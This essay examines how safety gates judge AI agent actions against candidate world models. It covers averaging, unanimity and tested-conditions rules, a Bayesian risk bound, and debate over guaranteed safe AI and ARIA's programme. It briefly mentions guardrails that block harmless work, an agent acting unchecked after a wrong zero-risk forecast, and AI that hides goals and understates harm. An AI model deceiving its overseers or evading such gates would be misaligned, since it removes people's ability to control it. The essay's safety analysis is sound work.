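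A gate can have a low rate of executed harm even when many of the actions it permits are harmful. If it permits only 2% of proposals and half of those are harmful, executed harm is 1% of all proposals. The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble the test actions, so it can't support a move from a pilot to full deployment. The developer also has to consider how the world might behave differently at full scale.

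### Three candidate models

Suppose a developer has three candidate world models for one kind of action and will accept a 1% risk of harm per action. The prior is the probability the developer gives each model before testing.

| Model | Prior | Harm per action in a pilot | Harm per action at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 0.1% | 20% |

Model C describes an action like taking the side road, which works well until everybody does it.

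The developer runs 20 pilot actions and none causes harm. The chance of that is 0.999²⁰, or 98%, under A or C, but 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, under B. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives posteriors (updated probabilities) of 94.3% for A, 0.13% for B and 5.5% for C.

An averaging rule approves the action if expected harm, weighted by these probabilities, is below 1%:

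- more pilot use: 94.3% × 0.1% + 0.13% × 20% + 5.5% × 0.1% = 0.13%
- full deployment: 94.3% × 0.1% + 0.13% × 20% + 5.5% × 20% = 1.2%

The pilot may continue, but full deployment is not permitted. More pilot data won't change this. A and C make the same predictions about the pilot, so A will stay 17 times as likely as C. Even if the data ruled out B, expected harm at full scale would still be 1.2%.

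To separate A from C, the developer has to test where their predictions differ, for example by deploying the action at full strength in one isolated region. Two harmless actions there would reduce expected harm at full scale to 0.84%. But the averaging rule would forbid that test, since its first action carries a 1.2% risk. It would also have forbidden the original pilot, because expected harm started at 2.1% and didn't fall below 1% until the fourth harmless action. A developer who uses this rule therefore needs a separate risk budget for experiments, with closer supervision. The 20-action pilot had a 12% chance of causing at least one harm.

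The averaging rule also depends heavily on the priors. If the developer had given C a prior of 3% and A 87%, expected harm at full scale would be 0.79%, and the rule would approve full deployment. No pilot result could show which prior was more reasonable.

A unanimity rule is less sensitive to this choice. It approves an action only if every model not yet rejected predicts less than 1% harm. Suppose the developer rejects a model once its probability falls below 1%. B is then rejected after the 11th harmless action. A and C both predict less than 1% harm for the pilot, but C still predicts 20% harm at full scale, so the rule does not approve full deployment whether C started at 5% or 3%. However, one far-fetched model can block a useful action for as long as its probability stays above the cutoff. A model that starts below the cutoff has no influence, even if there is no evidence against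 it. The candidates also have to differ from one another, because copies of one model can share its mistakes.

A tested-conditions rule needs no candidate models or priors. The developer lists the conditions that the tests covered, such as up to 1% of users and one version of the agent, and the gate refuses everything else, which immediately rules out full deployment. But without priors, 20 harmless actions show only that the risk is below about 14%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 299. The other two rules approve the pilot sooner because the developer was already 90% sure it was safe.

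| Rule | More pilot use | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Expected harm 0.13%: approve | Expected harm 1.2%: refuse |
| Unanimity | Highest prediction 0.1%: approve | Highest prediction 20%: refuse |
| Tested conditions | Harm could be up to 14%: refuse until 299 harmless actions | Not tested: refuse |

The tested-conditions rule still depends on judgment, because no two situations are identical. Someone has to decide that the number of users matters and the day of the week doesn't, and that decision is a claim about how the world works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a related safeguard, which is to refuse requests whose premise has almost zero probability under the world model, because the model's estimates of what would follow from such a premise can't be trusted. A sensible approach is to permit actions only under tested conditions and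 also apply one of the other rules to those actions.

### A bound on the true risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version of the unanimity rule keeps the true risk below the threshold with high probability. The proof starts with a possibly infinite list of theories, or candidate world models. One of them, *i**, is true, but nobody knows which.

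The proof relies on the fact that evidence seldom makes the true theory look very unlikely. As data arrive, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

P(i* | data) ≥ δ × P(i*),

where P(i*) is the true theory's prior. It follows that

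true risk of harm ≤ the largest value of P(i | data) × P(harm | i), over all theories *i*, divided by δ × P(i*).

This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the three-model example, take δ = 5% and the smallest prior, also 5%, so that the bound holds whichever model is true. The divisor is then 0.0025. After 20 harmless actions, the bound on the risk is 38% for the pilot and 444% for full deployment.

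Ranking the theories by posterior gives a stronger bound. The gate keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(i*), the gate keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any kept theory.

In the example, α has to be just under 0.0025 for 95% assurance. B's posterior is 0.0013 after 20 harmless actions, so the gate drops B and keeps A and C. With 95% assurance, the risk is then at most 0.1% in the pilot and 20% at full scale. For 99% assurance, α has to be below 0.0005, and B stays in the set until the 25th harmless action.

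The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Suppose the action is harmless for a month and harmful afterwards, which none of the three models allows for. The developer would do the same calculations and get the same reassuring figure for the pilot, but the guarantee would not apply. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories that fit the data best. Those theories can fit the pilot data very well and still be badly wrong about full deployment.

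A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it leaves less prior probability for each one. With a million theories that start out equally likely and δ = 5%, the gate would have to consider any theory with a posterior above about one in 20 million. Some of those would probably predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues identify limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

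One experiment tested several guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. An averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low, but allowed many when it was higher. The stronger bound's guardrail refused almost everything when α was close to zero. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail. But the game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. The guardrail was therefore most useful at settings where the theorem guarantees little.

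Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The developer therefore has to limit the total risk of each task and of all tasks together, as well as the risk of each action.

Checking each step accurately isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues ran an office agent's proposed steps in a sandbox and gave the gate the results instead of the world model's predictions. The agent scored 84.7 for safety, compared with 85.1 when the gate used the predictions, and violations still occurred later in the tasks.

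A newer proposal leaves the question of the missing theory open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. They argue that this makes it unlikely to develop hidden goals and understate harm to pursue them. Their guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, not to the real world. They say that whether those data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for model C.

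### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Guaranteed safe AI requires proof that a system is safe relative to a world model, and the debate over it is largely about whether an adequate model can exist. Dalrymple and colleagues don't think the model has to predict everything precisely, and they recommend conservative over-approximation, in which the model includes every outcome that might happen, even if some never would. For human behaviour, the model can specify a set of possibilities, and the verifier checks that the system is safe under each one.

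For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to predict where a pedestrian will go if it assumes that the pedestrian could move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. For a two-second plan, the car must avoid a circle around the pedestrian with a radius of 6 metres. For a ten-second plan, the radius is 30 metres, and the car could hardly use a city street. Over-approximation is therefore most practical over short periods and where physics limits what can happen. Physics doesn't limit what the readers of a published report do in this way, so a gate that allowed for everything they might do would never approve publication.

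Proponents also restrict the domain, so that the guarantee covers only conditions the model describes well. In Dalrymple's self-driving example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold as the car drives. If they don't, a backup system takes over that relies on weaker assumptions and has fewer safety requirements to meet.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that this will be enough for the most serious threats. He notes that engineers proved the software of the Perseverance Mars lander free of certain internal faults, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof didn't cover the rest. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To predict whether a chatbot's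 answer will mislead people, a model would also have to predict who will pass it on and to whom. Even a correct proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the actual machine matches the design.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

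A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson attacks an extreme version of the proposal, since nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The objection is fair, though such a machine might still make other dangerous pathogens. In another comment, Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticizes, accepts most of the specific points but expects AI to become much better at mathematics. Dickson had already agreed that AI would help with proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the missing models and measurements.

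Dalrymple and colleagues also note that many of the most worrying scenarios for losing control of AI involve a system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If AI can become that powerful, they consider it reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This argument has two weaknesses. The accurate model might exist only inside a system that nobody can inspect. An agent can also choose plans whose results are easy to predict, while a gate has to judge whatever the agent proposes.

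The critics seem right about the social world, at least for now. *AI and World Models* (2026), which supports the search for provably safe guardrails, argues that the world model must cover human society because unforeseen consequences are as likely there as in the physical world. But many useful guarantees don't require a model of society. For example, a developer may be able to prove that an agent can't send a certain database to an outside address. The developer still needs tests to find out whether readers could identify patients by combining a published table with other records, because that is a question about people.

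### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

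By late November 2025, ARIA had stopped selecting teams for the second phase of the programme's machine-learning research, a decision it took shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. Many of the abilities the teams would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that the programme would choose no team. ARIA decided instead to broaden its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

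Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, reports in its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million meant for training AI models had gone to the toolkit. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which was another reason for the change. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Neither document gives the failure of world models as a reason for the new focus, and ARIA said in November that its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged. But the new focus favours systems that are relatively easy to model, since a program's code largely determines what it does. A verified firewall could be very valuable, but it wouldn't show that anyone can model patients or markets. The new thesis suggests that for scientific models of epidemics, climate or economies, researchers may have to verify consistency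 instead of correctness. That comes close to accepting the critics' argument in those fields, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

### When permission should expire

Test results describe a particular agent and environment at a particular time, so permission based on them should have an end date. Suppose that in the three-model example, each month has a 2% chance of a change, such as one in a supplier's software, that raises the risk in the pilot to 20%. Expected harm in the pilot, initially 0.13%, would be 0.91% after two months and 1.3% after three. Under a 1% limit, permission should therefore expire after two months unless the developer runs new tests.

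Another 20 harmless actions would reduce by a factor of 85 the odds that a harmful change had occurred, and bring expected harm back to about 0.1%. The original 20 can't do this because they came before any change. Ordinary use can serve as a continuous retest, but only if somebody checks the outcomes and harm appears quickly.

Some events should end permission immediately, including a new version of the agent, a retrained world model and a large increase in users. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can persist through feedback and updates, so a new version may carry over old faults as well as add new ones.

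Monitoring can detect other changes before the end date. Ammann's toolkit is meant to compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and flag any that don't fit. This could catch a supplier's change, but it could not distinguish model C from model A during a pilot, because both predict the same observations until use expands.

An outdated permission can do more harm than no permission. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong forecast that makes an unsafe action look certified. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that received a forecast of zero risk and acted without checking further. People may also stop checking once a gate has approved something.

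### What refusals cost

Strict rules also block useful work. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) distinguishes the risk that remains after filtering from the loss of usability, which includes rejected harmless requests and delay. In Zhao's office tasks, the gate reduced task completion for three of the four models by about 1 to 8 points out of 100. It also raised the average number of tokens (word fragments) the models processed per task from about 135,000 to 850,000.

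The right risk limit depends on the stakes. If one harm is as bad as 100 successful actions are good, the break-even risk is about 1%. But refusing an action can cause harm too. Suppose a software update has a 2% chance of crashing a server, while leaving the server as it is carries a 5% chance of an equally damaging break-in. A 1% limit would block the update and leave the server at greater risk. The guardrail in the 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues avoids this mistake by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining.

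A gate can also postpone a decision. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that can pass an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. If a person reviews the held actions, the system loses fewer useful ones, but a single event can overwhelm the reviewers, as the San Francisco blackout did.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among a set of world models and can hand decisions to a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it needs the mentor's help falls to zero. This suggests that caution doesn't have to permanently limit an agent's performance or keep it dependent on a mentor. But the agent in the proof has unlimited computing power, and the result again depends on an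 assumption about which models are in the set.

In the three-model example, there is a 94% chance that the gate is blocking a safe full deployment. Suppose there would be a million uses a day, and one harm cancels out 100 successful actions. Finding out which model is true, and deploying only if it is A, would then be worth about 850,000 successful actions a day on average. That could justify a large budget for a full-strength test in one isolated region. But skipping the test and deploying everywhere on the present evidence would do more harm than good on average.
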